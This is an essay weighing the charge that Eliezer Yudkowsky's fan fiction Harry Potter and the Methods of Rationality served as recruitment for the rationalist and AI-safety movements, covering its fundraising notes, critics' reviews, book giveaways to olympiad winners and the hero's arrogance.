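# Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality as Recruitment: The Critics and the Replies

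## The book and the charge against it

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is Harry Potter fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher. He posted it in instalments on FanFiction.Net between 28 February 2010 and 14 March 2015. It covers a single school year in 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words, roughly three-fifths the length of J. K. Rowling's seven novels combined. Critics say Yudkowsky used the book to recruit readers into the community that grew up around his essays and to win them over to its belief that AI may destroy humanity. Some of these critics call the community a cult.

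The book spread widely even though nobody could legally sell it. Volunteers translated at least parts of it into fifteen languages, and 110 voice actors took part in a podcast version. In 2018, a crowdfunding campaign in Russia to print the translation drew 7,278 backers and raised about $175,000. Its organiser, Mikhail Samin, had planned to print 1,000 copies but printed about 21,000.

### The story

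In Rowling's books Harry grows up with an aunt and uncle who mistreat him. In HPMOR his aunt Petunia has married an Oxford professor, and the couple bring Harry up at home on science and the study of reasoning. He arrives in the wizarding world at eleven, expecting it to make sense, and tells the adults when it does not. When Professor McGonagall turns herself into a cat, he protests that she has violated the conservation of energy and demands to know how she can think with a cat-sized brain. Later he wants her to buy him a healer's kit. In a passage that a reader quoted in an early LessWrong thread about the book, he tells her that if she refuses, he will "conclude you're another crazy adult I can't talk to" and plan how to get one anyway.

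At school Harry experiments with spells alongside Hermione Granger and Draco Malfoy. He likes and trusts his mentor, Professor Quirrell, who thinks in a similar way. Quirrell persuades him to help free Bellatrix Black from the wizard prison Azkaban. Near the end Quirrell turns out to be Voldemort, the villain of the original series, who has framed Hermione for attempted murder and then had her killed. These lies and crimes matter to anyone asking whether Yudkowsky endorses what Quirrell teaches.

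Harry also refuses to accept death. He works out that the Dementors, the monsters that guard Azkaban, are shadows of death, and he destroys one. After Hermione dies, he vows to bring her back, and he succeeds. Voldemort learns of prophecies that Harry will endanger the world and forces him to swear a magically binding vow never to risk destroying it. At the end, Harry plans to use the Philosopher's Stone to restore people's health and youth.

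That vow is the closest the plot comes to AI safety, the author's professional concern. The book is not explicitly about the subject, as 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* (2023) points out, though at least one fan read the Sorting Hat's musings on self-awareness as a stand-in for machine consciousness.

Opinions of the book's literary quality vary widely. The law professor William Baude called it "one of my favorite books written this millennium" in a March 2015 post for The Washington Post, which is still available on The Volokh Conspiracy under the title *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality is complete*. In 2023, Amanda Silberling of TechCrunch found it "admittedly entertaining" but also "really tedious", and called its hero a "know-it-all". Of nearly 19,000 ratings on Goodreads, 63 percent are five stars and 3 percent are one star. These ratings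 probably overstate its appeal, since people who dislike a book this long seldom finish it, and Yudkowsky's preface advised anyone still unconvinced after chapter 10 to give up.

### The author and the organisations around him

Yudkowsky has argued since the early 2000s that AI much more capable than people could wipe them out without hating them. In an interview that Cal Newport describes in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky compared humanity to ants on a building site, which the builders kill without meaning to. His 2025 book on the subject is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

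He helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000. It first aimed to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, and over the following years it turned to the dangers. In 2013 it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, shifted from public outreach towards mathematical research. Public outreach was therefore a larger part of his employer's work during HPMOR's first three years than it was later.

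Between 2006 and 2009 he also wrote the Sequences, several hundred essays on how people reason badly and how they might do better. LessWrong, the forum he launched in 2009, grew out of these essays, and its readers became the core of the people who call themselves rationalists. Two days before the last chapter of HPMOR appeared, MIRI (2015) grouped the book with the essays, describing it on its blog as Yudkowsky's "other well-known rationality book". Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong today, also maintains the book's website.

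The dispute also involves the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and the effective altruism movement. CFAR runs workshops on reasoning, and Yudkowsky appealed for money for it in his notes to readers. In *Progress Report, Mar 2014* (2014), he explained that the workshops made a profit but not enough to pay for the rest of CFAR's work. Effective altruism is a separate movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. Many people are both effective altruists and rationalists, and much of the movement treats reducing the risk from AI as a top priority.

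### What counts as recruitment

404 Media's coverage shows how easily descriptions of the book's purpose shift. In November 2023 OpenAI's board briefly made Emmett Shear its interim chief executive, and the outlet reported that a minor character in HPMOR bears his name. The same article describes the book as written "explicitly as a recruiting tool", but also says Yudkowsky's aim was to expose people to "rational thinking". In the notes to its podcast *OpenAI, Harry Potter Fanfic, and Hackers Who Gamble*, the outlet calls the book a recruiting tool "to the effective altruist movement". Showing people how to think and enlisting them in a movement are different aims, and evidence of the first does not establish the second. The article's writer, who admits to not having read the book, does not distinguish between them.

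Teaching gives readers facts or skills that stay useful whatever they come to think of the teacher. Yudkowsky sets this as a standard for the whole genre on the book's *More Info* page, where he writes that the hero should win by thinking in "understandable patterns that readers can, in principle, adopt for themselves". Persuasion aims to change a belief, and a reader might finish HPMOR convinced that death is an evil to abolish without joining anything.

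There was plenty of marketing around HPMOR, and the fan-run encyclopedia Fanlore preserves much of it in its entry *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Yudkowsky asked readers to blog, tweet and plug the story, and then to go to LessWrong for the Sequences, calling the story "but a shadow" of them. In August 2011 he tied the pace of publication to a Singularity Institute fundraising drive that had raised $39,000 of its $125,000 target. Finished chapters would come out every six days, or every five once the drive reached $50,000, every four at $75,000, and every three at the full target. One reader called this "completely unacceptable". Another thought it harmless, because the chapters were coming anyway and nobody would give to a cause they disliked in order to read one two days early. The marketing continued in 2025, when *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, an interview with Yudkowsky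 about the novel's characters, opened with a plea to pre-order his forthcoming non-fiction book.

Recruitment goes further than any of these because the recruit starts to work for a group or cause, or to count himself a member. By this test, regular support for the institute is closer to joining than a donation made to speed up the next chapter, which is more like a purchase. Yudkowsky's preface also included one item of recruitment in the literal sense, a link to "Open job positions at a related nonprofit" listed among links to fan art and e-books.

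Cult recruitment, as the term is used here, also requires that the recruiters hide what the group is or what it will demand, and that the recruit come to depend on the leader or the group. Popular checklists are looser. In a 2012 LessWrong discussion on whether the community looked like a cult, a commenter who supported the Singularity Institute listed some worrying features: core members shared a house, followers had to rebuild their thinking around new concepts, and the institute asked for unusually large donations and presented itself as best placed to prevent an apocalypse. These may be good reasons for suspicion, but none is a deception, and most have little to do with whether a member can leave. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from troubled groups inside and outside the community, comes closer to the definition used here in Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist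 Cults?*. She says that people leave the same group with very different experiences, and that much depends on whether they felt "secure enough to push back or leave".

C. S. Lewis's Narnia books are a useful test of these definitions, since few people doubt that they carry a message. Lewis was a well-known defender of Christianity, and his lion Aslan dies in a guilty boy's place and rises again. Lewis later wrote that such a story could slip past the "watchful dragons" of Sunday-school solemnity. This is persuasion that a child may not notice. Aslan even takes a small step towards recruitment in *The Voyage of the Dawn Treader*, when he tells the children that he has another name in their own world and that they must learn to know him by it. But Lewis did not appeal for funds alongside the chapters or run an organisation for his readers to join. The churches the story might lead them to were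 public, and anyone could look up what they taught. Narnia is therefore not cult recruitment, even though Lewis had a purpose that some readers missed.

HPMOR differs because its author was alive, employed by one of the organisations in question, and writing to his readers between chapters. Fanlore quotes a hostile reader who compared it to Ayn Rand's novels, in which the reader felt the plot was "merely a vehicle for bludgeoning the reader" with a worldview. Rand is the closer parallel for recruitment, since an associate of hers sold courses in her philosophy to people who had discovered it through her fiction. Yet most of what looks like recruitment in HPMOR is outside the story, in the preface, the author's notes and the website. Some fans made this distinction themselves in 2011. One who objected to the fundraising accepted that the book had some tie to the institute's mission, but said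 the two had "always remained separate" until then, and that readers could benefit from the book's lessons without believing the institute's claims.

### The claims inside the charge

"HPMOR is cult recruitment" packs several claims together, and different people press different ones.

- Purpose: Yudkowsky wrote the book to recruit. 404 Media states this as fact.
- Effect: the book did bring people in, whatever its author wanted. Bloomberg Businessweek (2023), in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With the AI Apocalypse*, tells of Sonia Joseph, who first read it at 14 and found Yudkowsky's warnings about AI when she looked for more of his writing. A podcaster, Anthea, in *A Podcast of Very Low Probability*, goes much further and presents it as the fan fiction "that created the modern world".
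- Concealment: readers could not see where the book led. An anonymous fan made a narrow version of this complaint in 2011, that Yudkowsky had founded the institute he was raising money for and was "trying to hide that".
- The attitude of the hero: Harry's manner teaches contempt for people outside the circle. The pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1, in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, who gave the book one and a half stars out of five, is the critic to answer here.
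- The nature of the group: what waits at the end of the road is a cult or a harmful ideology. Vice's *HPMOR* page carries a headline asking whether Yudkowsky was "Spearheading the New Dianetics", after the self-help system from which Scientology grew. The critic Elizabeth Sandifer ties his ideas to the far right. Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, discuss TESCREAL, their acronym for seven ideologies that include rationalism and effective altruism, a grouping that Ozy Brennan disputes in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*.

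The concealment claim shows why the parts of the charge need to be considered separately. In the fundraising note that angered the fan, Yudkowsky called the institute "the nonprofit I work at", so he disclosed an interest, though not that he was a founder. But he also wrote on LessWrong that he felt "fairly strongly about not mixing" talk of safe AI into the story. Friendly readers will see this as tact, though suspicious ones will see it as bait.

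A critic can hold some of these claims and reject others. Jeff Kaufman, in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2010), considered the book "an author tract" meant to spread Yudkowsky's ideas, but was enjoying it greatly. The book could also draw people into a movement without having been written to do so. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for effective altruist projects, paid $28,000 to give copies to winners of mathematics olympiads, partly because some leading effective altruists had come to the movement through the book. The grant is good evidence of how a funder saw HPMOR in 2019, but it is very weak evidence of what Yudkowsky intended in 2010.

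The full charge of cult recruitment is the hardest to prove, because it requires showing all three of its elements: that the book draws readers into a group, that it conceals this purpose, and that the group keeps people dependent on it. Harry's contempt for other people is not part of the definition, but it would matter if readers picked it up, because someone who has learned to discount what outsiders say has fewer people to turn to when he wants to leave.

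## Was the book written to draw readers towards beliefs about AI?

Yudkowsky has explained several times how he came to write HPMOR, and most of his explanations do not mention AI. On his personal website, he writes that he began it "just for fun in my downtime" from a nonfiction book about rationality, unsure whether anyone would be interested. In March 2015 he told David Whelan of Vice that he had been reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction when the plot "spontaneously burped itself into existence" in his mind. When a reader later asked which parts of the story were the point of it, he replied in the comments on *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore* that the ideas grew out of wanting to do his own version of such fiction "rather than some grand scheme". The very first version, in which young Harry watched in horror as Snape tortured Voldemort into permanent insanity, would also be an odd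 starting point for a book planned as recruitment.

Yudkowsky has an obvious motive to remember writing for fun now that he is accused of recruiting, but he said much the same in 2010, before the row over fundraising. Two months into the serial, in a note preserved on Fanlore, he told readers he had started it partly "to prove to myself that I could still write thousands of words" a day, on something easier than the rationality book he was stuck on. He may have had other motives too, since he gave this as only part of the reason.

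Yudkowsky sets out some of his reasons for writing the book in *Hero Licensing* (2017), an imaginary conversation that he wrote mostly in 2014 and the fullest account he has given. His 2010 self defends the book to a sceptic named Pat Modesto while his 2014 self looks on, masked. The younger Yudkowsky first says that the story comes quickly and takes little energy, and that he wants to know why his nonfiction does not. He also dislikes the way other authors write supposedly intelligent characters. When Pat asks how any of this helps to save the world, he answers that nonfiction conveys facts and fiction conveys experiences. Two years of blogging had not passed on enough real skill, and he hoped readers might learn more from sharing the thoughts of someone trying to be rational. Pat asks whether he thinks this will eventually matter to saving the world, and he replies, "Mm, more or less."

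For Yudkowsky, saving the world means above all surviving AI, so this is an indirect admission of purpose. The story teaches people to think, and people who think well are more likely to help. The visitor teases his younger self for being careful not to say what he really hopes the book will do. Yet the same dialogue contains evidence against a planned campaign. Pat asks how much one character can affect an average reader and how many people will read the book. The visitor says none of these questions occurred to him in 2010, though someone designing a recruiting tool would surely have wondered about the size of the audience.

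404 Media says Yudkowsky wrote the book "explicitly as a recruiting tool" but cites no source. The closest thing to a source in his own words is *Author's Note 119* (Yudkowsky, 2015), published four days before the final chapter. In it, he announced that MIRI wanted a new executive and "competent mathematicians" to work on alignment, the problem of making advanced AI do what people actually want. He also complained that his plans were hard to explain briefly, giving as one example why Harry Potter fan fiction "would be a good way to recruit International Mathematical Olympiadists" for that work. The olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils.

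Yudkowsky's plain use of the word "recruit" supports the critics, but by then he knew that the book had already helped to recruit at least one person. *Hero Licensing* lists among the book's successes by early 2014 an olympiad gold medallist who had come to several of MIRI's workshops. The remark may therefore describe a plan he had from the start or a result he noticed later. His other example in the same sentence is two years of blogging about rationality, which he calls the best way to prepare a nonprofit for mathematical work on alignment. That example makes an early plan somewhat more believable. But the same note describes HPMOR as "a wacky fanfiction I was doing in my downtime", and he lists forgetting this among his mistakes.

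The note also shows how much the interests of his organisations had come to affect his fiction. He wrote that his stories had been bad as well as good for public relations, and that this had hurt the projects he was associated with. He was holding back an epilogue partly because it would cause new controversy. But he also refused to write "safely", because that would spoil the work and his pleasure in it.

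Yudkowsky probably began HPMOR as a diversion with a teaching purpose, then used it to help his employer once he had an audience. By August 2011 he was tying chapters to donations, and later he appealed to readers on behalf of CFAR. It is therefore wrong to say that he started the book in 2010 explicitly as a recruiting tool, though the term fairly describes one of the uses he had found for it by 2015.

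### AI inside the story

Very little of the plot even alludes to AI. The clearest allusion is in *Chapter 109*, where a magic mirror guards the Philosopher's Stone. Harry reads out the runes on its frame as gibberish beginning "noitilov detalo partxe". Read backwards, with the spaces moved, they spell "I show not your face but your coherent extrapolated volition". "Coherent extrapolated volition" is Yudkowsky's name for an idea he published in 2004, that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

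Quirrell then tells Harry a legend about the mirror. Some inhabitants of Atlantis foresaw the end of their world and tried to build a device that could grant wishes with unlimited magic. The "vastly harder task" was to prevent the catastrophes that any sane person would expect from it. Other Atlanteans sometimes praised the project but put other things ahead of helping, and the few who worked on it did so in "pointlessly annoying" conditions. Atlantis fell before they finished.

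Readers who knew MIRI would recognise a rueful portrait of it, while others would just see a good magic mirror. Neither Harry nor Quirrell mentions a thinking machine. The allusion may have led some readers to look it up, and one remarked that the entire fan base had just googled the phrase. But it comes 108 chapters into the book, more than three years after Yudkowsky first named his institute above a chapter and asked for money, so it would have been a very slow way to introduce readers to the subject.

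Harry's vow never to risk destroying the world can be read in a similar way, because it binds someone whose powers may soon outgrow everyone's control. In the 2025 comments, a reader speculated that runaway AI was one obvious way for the book's prophecies of destruction to come true. But someone could finish all 660,000 words of the book without coming across the argument that AI might kill everyone.

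The story argues at length that death is an enemy, that the world could really end, and that a clever person who sees the danger ought to do something about it. A reader who came to LessWrong already believing these things would more easily accept arguments about the danger of AI. This is persuasion about values, and Yudkowsky does it openly, since Harry's war on death drives much of the plot.

### Whether readers could see where it led

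The best-developed argument for concealment comes from RationalWiki, a collectively written website whose editors rebut, and often mock, what they regard as pseudoscience. In the article *LessWrong*, they argue that the forum drew most of its first users from transhumanists, people who hope to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology. They say it then stressed rationality to attract people who would have been put off by talk of an AI apocalypse. They add, citing LessWrong's own surveys, that HPMOR has brought in many newcomers since 2010. Together, these claims make the novel the first of several steps towards increasingly strange ideas.

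Two remarks in a footnote support the argument. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, told a journalist that the institute "had learned to hide some of its more radical ideas" and emphasise rationality instead. Yudkowsky said that plenty of people would be interested in thinking skills without necessarily accepting "the whole 'save humanity' thing".

Vassar's admission is the most damaging evidence on this question, although "hide" is the journalist's paraphrase and Vassar was describing the institute, not the novel. Yudkowsky's remark is easier to defend. If some people want lessons in reasoning but have no interest in AI, it is reasonable to offer them only the lessons, and that would also explain why CFAR became a separate organisation in 2012. Both men were speaking to the press, which suggests they were not trying to keep the strategy secret. RationalWiki attributes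 the suggestion of deception to "some critics" rather than making it itself, and says the useful essays are useful whatever the leading members care about.

James D. Miller, an economist at Smith College who knew Yudkowsky and had given money to the institute, described the same mechanism with approval in his 2012 book *Singularity Rising*. He called HPMOR an "excellent marketing strategy" for a prophecy of doom that sounds like pseudoscience, because its lessons in rationality could overcome readers' scepticism. Miller also found the strategy "profoundly arrogant", since it assumes that anyone who becomes more rational will come to share Yudkowsky's opinions, but he added that he thought Yudkowsky was right.

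A donor and a hostile wiki give the same account of how the book works, so it is unlikely that either invented it. They disagree about whether the method is fair. If the lessons are sound, readers can apply them to Yudkowsky's claims about AI as easily as to anything else, and Miller's marketing comes close to ordinary education. But if Yudkowsky chose the lessons because they lead to his conclusion, readers are less free to make up their own minds than they feel. The story alone cannot settle this, but LessWrong at least encouraged members to question its ideas, and even RationalWiki's editors concede that people there sometimes changed their minds when given a good argument.

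David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator and veteran critic of the rationalists, often comes up in arguments about RationalWiki. In *Reliable Sources*, the pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains reports that Gerard is RationalWiki's system administrator and has edited it more than 30,000 times. TracingWoodgrains accuses Gerard of using Wikipedia's rules on sources to favour outlets he agrees with. He also says that Gerard gives interviews to journalists on subjects he cares about, then makes sure Wikipedia quotes their articles. TracingWoodgrains is an opponent of Gerard who has taken part in the discussions around a leading rationalist blog, and he warns readers that he has "strong opinions about the matter". Gerard declined to comment for the piece.

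Even if every accusation against Gerard is true, it does little to weaken the argument about HPMOR. Many editors wrote RationalWiki's unsigned article, so it would be wrong to treat its claims about the book as Gerard's own. The article's best evidence is what Vassar and Yudkowsky told a journalist, and Gerard's dislike of them doesn't affect whether they said it.

The public record is a better guide than anyone's motives to whether Yudkowsky concealed the book's connection to his causes. From the start, he posted the story on FanFiction.Net under the pen name "Less Wrong", which was also the forum's name. In October 2010 Jeff Kaufman recognised it as a tract for the author's ideas after ten chapters, though he had already read a little of Yudkowsky's other work. The August 2011 appeal appeared at the head of chapter 73 and named the Singularity Institute. From 2012 the notes on the book's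 website promoted the institute and later CFAR, and the March 2015 note linked to MIRI's research. Hostile fans easily saw the connection. One wrote in 2011 that Yudkowsky's eventual aim was to get more people, and hence more donations, for his "apocalyptic+messianic cult".

Defenders reply that this is ordinary advocacy. The fan who found the 2011 fundraising drive harmless compared it to someone shaving his head on YouTube for charity. Another fan-fiction writer, who plainly could not stand Yudkowsky, pointed out that he and his friends also advertised their commercial work in their author's notes. Campaigners of every kind use stories to interest people in causes they would otherwise ignore, and they do not usually state all their beliefs at the start.

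This reply is convincing for adults who followed the serial and read the notes. It is weaker for teenagers, and for people who met the story as an e-book, a podcast or a printed gift and may never have seen the notes. Yudkowsky could have said in one sentence of his preface that he worked on the danger from AI and hoped some readers would take an interest. The preface preserved on Fanlore has only the link to jobs at "a related nonprofit", which it does not name. He was coy about the AI work there, but fell well short of hiding it.

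### How many people it brought in

Funders have treated the book as an effective way to reach gifted students. For example, in *April 2019* (2019), the Long-Term Future Fund recommended a $28,000 grant for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies to winners of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. A private donor provided the money instead, before the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's payment, reached a decision.

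In the fund's write-up, which 404 Media quotes, the managers said that the leading figures who had come in through HPMOR also credited it with shaping much of their work on the long-term future. The managers also liked that its characters "viscerally care about humanity" and act on it. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that nobody had shown this to be the best use of $28,000. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who made the case for the grant, replied that recruiting the winners should not be the aim. He thought it would be wrong to try to persuade school pupils to join the community, and wanted instead to teach them thinking skills and help them start considering the long-term future.

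Habryka's reply correctly distinguishes teaching from recruitment, but it will not reassure a suspicious reader that he preferred HPMOR partly because it did not look like advocacy. Some olympiad organisers already enjoyed it, he argued, while the other proposed books would look more like material for drawing students into an in-group.

Among people who had first heard of effective altruism through a book, 5 percent named HPMOR, according to the only survey figure in 404 Media's report. The book's share of everyone surveyed would be smaller. If a tenth of them had come through books, HPMOR would account for one person in 200. The figure could also be too low as a measure of the book's influence, because someone who went from HPMOR to LessWrong and first read about effective altruism there might not name a book. It also concerns effective altruists rather than the rationalists, the community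 closest to the book.

The strongest claims come from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and probably the best-known rationalist blogger. In a September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Alexander recalled that he and others had once gently told Yudkowsky that fan fiction might not be the best use of his time, and he now thinks they were completely wrong. He still meets bright young MIT students who work on AI safety. When he asks them in public why they do, they mention their advisor. "Later in private they admit it was the fanfic." He estimated that the fan fiction had probably brought Yudkowsky "a few billion dollars in free labor" at the salaries AI companies now pay.

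The billions are partly a joke, but the students are good evidence of a kind that surveys rarely provide. They say the book is why they do their work, and working for a cause counts as recruitment in the sense used here. But Alexander does not say how many students there are, and those who confide in a famous rationalist are not a typical sample of the book's readers, or even of AI safety researchers.

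All this evidence comes from people who joined, so it cannot show what happened to everyone else who read the book. Suppose 300,000 people read HPMOR and 3,000 of them later joined a movement that now has 6,000 members. Only 1% of readers would have joined, but someone who met the members might think the book was very persuasive because half of them had read it.

In Russia, paying for the book was evidently much more common than attending rationalist events. More than 7,000 people backed the 2018 printing, and its organiser sent some copies to libraries and to schools as prizes for olympiad winners. At about the same time, according to the Long-Term Future Fund, Kocherga, the rationalists' meeting place in Moscow, drew roughly 100 people a week to its events. The comparison is rough, because one venue in one city is a poor measure of a national community, and a reader can take up the cause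 without going to meetings.

The numbers also don't show who would have joined anyway. A novel about a boy who tests magic by experiment appeals to the sort of teenager who might have found LessWrong through a search engine or a friend. Some of Alexander's students might still have come to AI safety through their advisors. The book may have affected when these people joined, or only how they explain why they did.

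To find out, someone would have to give copies to randomly chosen students, withhold them from similar students, and compare the two groups years later. The olympiad prizes were a good opportunity to do this. Alexander turned down a later proposal to hand out copies to students in Bangalore because he feared the anger that the earlier giveaway had caused, although someone had calculated that this would be a very cheap way to grow the movement. But he suggested that he might reimburse another donor who paid for it if somebody then produced evidence that it had done good.

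## Harry's arrogance and what it teaches

Many readers dislike Harry without suspecting Yudkowsky of anything worse than writing an irritating child. To turn that dislike into a complaint about recruitment, a critic has to make four claims:

1. Readers identify with Harry.
2. The story keeps proving him right and making the people around him look foolish.
3. Readers learn from this to discount what outsiders think.
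4. Having discounted outsiders, they trust Yudkowsky on disputed matters such as the danger of AI.

Anyone can check the claim about the story by reading it. The other claims are about what readers think, so quoting the book can't establish them.

su3su2u1, who wrote the full review over a bottle of Scotch in March 2015, comes closest to making the whole argument. The reviewer says "we are clearly supposed to identify with" Harry and accuses Yudkowsky of building a silly world to suit him. On what readers learn from this, su3su2u1 only asks a question: do people go on to the Sequences so that they can stop being one of Harry's foils and share his point of view? AI comes up in an aside about readers commenting on a chapter, whom su3su2u1 would like to talk out of donating to MIRI. But the review never says that Harry's manner is what made them want to give.

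Other critics don't go nearly so far. In *Not For Everyone*, a review on the fan encyclopedia TV Tropes, RedHudsonicus (2013) complained that Harry felt like a stand-in for the author, but thought the book well written and did not mention recruitment. The podcaster Anthea says in *How I Learned to Start Worrying*, from HPMoR and the Limits of Rationality, that she doesn't like Harry and that trying to read him and his creator charitably is "exhausting".

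### A world that suits him

In HPMOR, su3su2u1 argues, intelligence is the only trait that matters, and the characters mostly use it to manipulate one another. The treatment of Ron Weasley, Harry's best friend in Rowling's books, is good evidence for this. Harry asks Ron to call him "Mr. Spoo" so that nobody will recognise him. Ron says "Sure Harry", and Harry decides that Ron is an idiot. When Draco suggests that Harry doesn't see any reason for Ron to exist, Harry answers, "Pretty much." As su3su2u1 points out, Harry reaches this verdict without any of the careful updating on evidence that he preaches.

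Harry also divides people into real people and NPCs ("non-player characters"), the figures in a game who have no minds of their own. A reader could take this as a joke about Rowling, whose wizards often do whatever her plot requires. But su3su2u1 complains that Yudkowsky makes his own wizards behave like NPCs, so that Harry's contempt looks like good judgement.

At the wizards' bank, for example, Harry learns that the goblins will turn silver into coins for a fee of about 5 percent. He could buy silver with gold in the ordinary world, have the goblins mint it, swap the silver coins for gold ones and start again with more gold. Rowling had set the rate at 17 silver coins to one gold coin, but Yudkowsky added the low minting fee, which creates a way to get rich that no wizard has noticed. su3su2u1 liked the subject but found the solution lazy.

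Freethought Blogs' *Review of Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2015) is more forgiving. The reviewer agrees that early on Harry "can do no wrong", but thinks the jokes and the lessons justify a stupid world. Later the lessons turn into arguments with other characters, and it isn't always clear who is right, though the reviewer sometimes suspects that Yudkowsky still sides with Harry. The review calls Harry a Mary Sue, fan-fiction slang for an implausibly perfect character, but the reviewer later withdrew the term as too harsh. One commenter had the opposite experience, finding Harry merely observant at first and a Mary Sue later, when all his opponents were fools.

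In *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, Yudkowsky answers that almost everyone in the book is the main character from their own point of view. He lists seven characters, including Harry and McGonagall, who each believe they are the only sane person around, "with considerable justification". This fairly answers the charge that he wrote everyone but Harry as an NPC. It is less reassuring about what readers learn, because a story in which seven people have good reason to think everyone else is mad will do little to discourage a clever teenager from thinking the same.

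Harry traces his own version of this belief to the time his mother asked him to return a pan to a neighbour two streets away, after there had been muggings near their home. When he said he might get mugged, she told him not to say such things and made him go. He concluded that everyone who was supposed to protect him "was actually crazy". su3su2u1 recognises the theme from the Sequences, where everyone except the trained rationalist is insane.

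Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for making adults unhelpful. In the interview he says that children in such stories could usually end the plot by asking an adult for help, so he gave his child characters reasons to distrust every adult available. Harry sees Dumbledore set fire to what looks like a chicken, and McGonagall tells him that she doesn't want to hear anything bad about Quirrell, the Defence Professor. This explanation makes the pattern look less like a doctrine, though it doesn't change the effect on any reader who learns from the story to distrust adults.

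### Hermione

Hermione is the obvious counterexample to the claim that everyone except Harry is a fool. Yudkowsky points out that she beats Harry in every class but broomstick riding, and says that by the end she has taken over his role as the brash young hero. She also has a firmer conscience than Harry. Yudkowsky recalls that Quirrell had to go to great lengths to set her against Draco because she kept refusing to do anything evil.

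su3su2u1's complaint is about how little she gets to decide. She founds a society to produce more heroines, and it takes on the school bullies until it is out of its depth and Harry and Quirrell have to rescue it. Afterwards Harry and Dumbledore discuss whether they should have let the girls try. Later she dies, and Voldemort brings her back as a nearly indestructible immortal, whom Harry makes "more or less" his lab assistant. su3su2u1 doesn't think Yudkowsky meant to slight her, since hardly anyone but Quirrell has much agency.

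Yudkowsky's account of how he wrote Hermione mostly supports this. He had not planned the society, and added it so that her arrest for attempted murder would not seem abrupt. He planned from the start for a troll to kill her, because the troll never did any serious harm in the dozens of other fan fictions he had read. He developed her character as a hero afterwards, as what he calls a "rationalization" of that idea.

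An early scene in which Harry teaches Hermione about the tendency to look only for evidence that confirms a guess is more relevant to recruitment. She resents his "oh-so-superior tone", but she cares more about finding out what she did wrong. su3su2u1, who used to teach undergraduates, thinks readers who don't already know the material have to put up with the same condescension to learn it, while those who do can enjoy condescending along with Harry. The reviewer considers this bad teaching. It also gives readers a reason to want to be on Harry's side.

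### The cat and the conservation of energy

Whether readers should trust Harry depends partly on whether he knows what he is talking about. su3su2u1, who claims a doctorate and nearly a decade of calculations for the search for the Higgs boson, says that most of the book's science is wrong. The critic's chapter notes contain examples of errors but no count. The best-known example is Harry's reaction when McGonagall turns into a cat. *The Methods of Rationality*, LessWrong's copy of the book, opens with a shortened version of that reaction.

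TV Tropes quotes the full wording, in which Harry says conservation of energy is "implied by the form of the quantum Hamiltonian", and that rejecting it "destroys unitarity and then you get FTL signalling" (faster-than-light signalling). The Hamiltonian is the mathematical expression for a system's energy, and in quantum mechanics it also determines how the system changes over time. Unitarity guarantees, among other things, that the probabilities of all possible outcomes keep adding up to one.

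su3su2u1 objects that Harry has the connection wrong. Energy is conserved because the laws of physics are the same today as they were yesterday, a result that the mathematician Emmy Noether proved. Unitarity is a separate matter, and a system can have it without conserving energy. The reviewer also notes that McGonagall had just levitated Harry's father, which should already have broken the law, and that Harry had found this an anticlimax. Harry would have done better to talk about perpetual motion, since a wizard who can levitate water back to the top of a dam can generate power for ever.

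The reviewer is right that giving up conservation of energy does not destroy unitarity. The average energy of a quantum system, ⟨H⟩, changes at the rate ⟨∂H/∂t⟩, so it stays constant if the Hamiltonian H does not depend on time. If H does vary, as it does for an atom in a changing external field, the atom can gain or lose energy while its probabilities still add up to one, as unitarity requires.

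But Harry is closer to right than the reviewer claims, and the editors of TV Tropes also go too far when they call the whole rant "nonsense". His first step is roughly right, because the Hamiltonians of fundamental physics normally don't vary with time. His last step is also partly right, although su3su2u1 says that none of this has much to do with signalling. Suppose two people far apart share a pair of entangled particles. If one of them could suppress some of the possible outcomes in a way that broke unitarity, the odds for the other person's measurement would shift at once, and the two could use that shift to send a message.

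He also has more reason to be shocked by the transformation into a cat than by the levitation. Lifting an 80-kilogram man by one metre takes about 800 joules, which some unseen source could supply. If a 60-kilogram woman becomes a 5-kilogram cat, the missing mass is equivalent to about 5 × 10¹⁸ joules, or more than a thousand megatons of TNT.

The main problem with the passage is that few readers could work this out. Most would learn only that Harry sounds clever, so the passage fails Yudkowsky's own standard of showing thinking that readers can adopt. The scene does make fun of Harry a little. When he asks about the cat-sized brain, McGonagall answers "Magic", and when he protests that she would have to be a god, she says nobody has called her that before. Harry also gets some physics right, and su3su2u1 gives him full credit for a later remark about the energy that antimatter would release.

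### What Harry's mistakes cost

Defenders say that Harry is meant to be wrong often. *Methods of Rationality (Fanfiction)*, a page on the community's own wiki by Yudkowsky, 75th and others, puts his skill at about that of Yudkowsky at 18, "massively flawed but still pretty darned impressive". In the 2025 interview, Yudkowsky describes Harry as himself at that age with "all the brakes taken off", someone who charges ahead because not enough bad things have happened to him yet.

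su3su2u1's reply, in effect, is that bad things never do happen to him, or never last: "Nothing that happens ever matters." Several of Harry's early mistakes fit this description. He blackmails McGonagall into telling him about a prophecy, and she goes on treating him almost as an equal. He misuses a device for travelling a few hours into the past, so she locks it, and he then pays another student to carry messages back in time for him. He takes on a huge debt to Draco's father to save Hermione from prison and does nothing about it, and her death cancels it.

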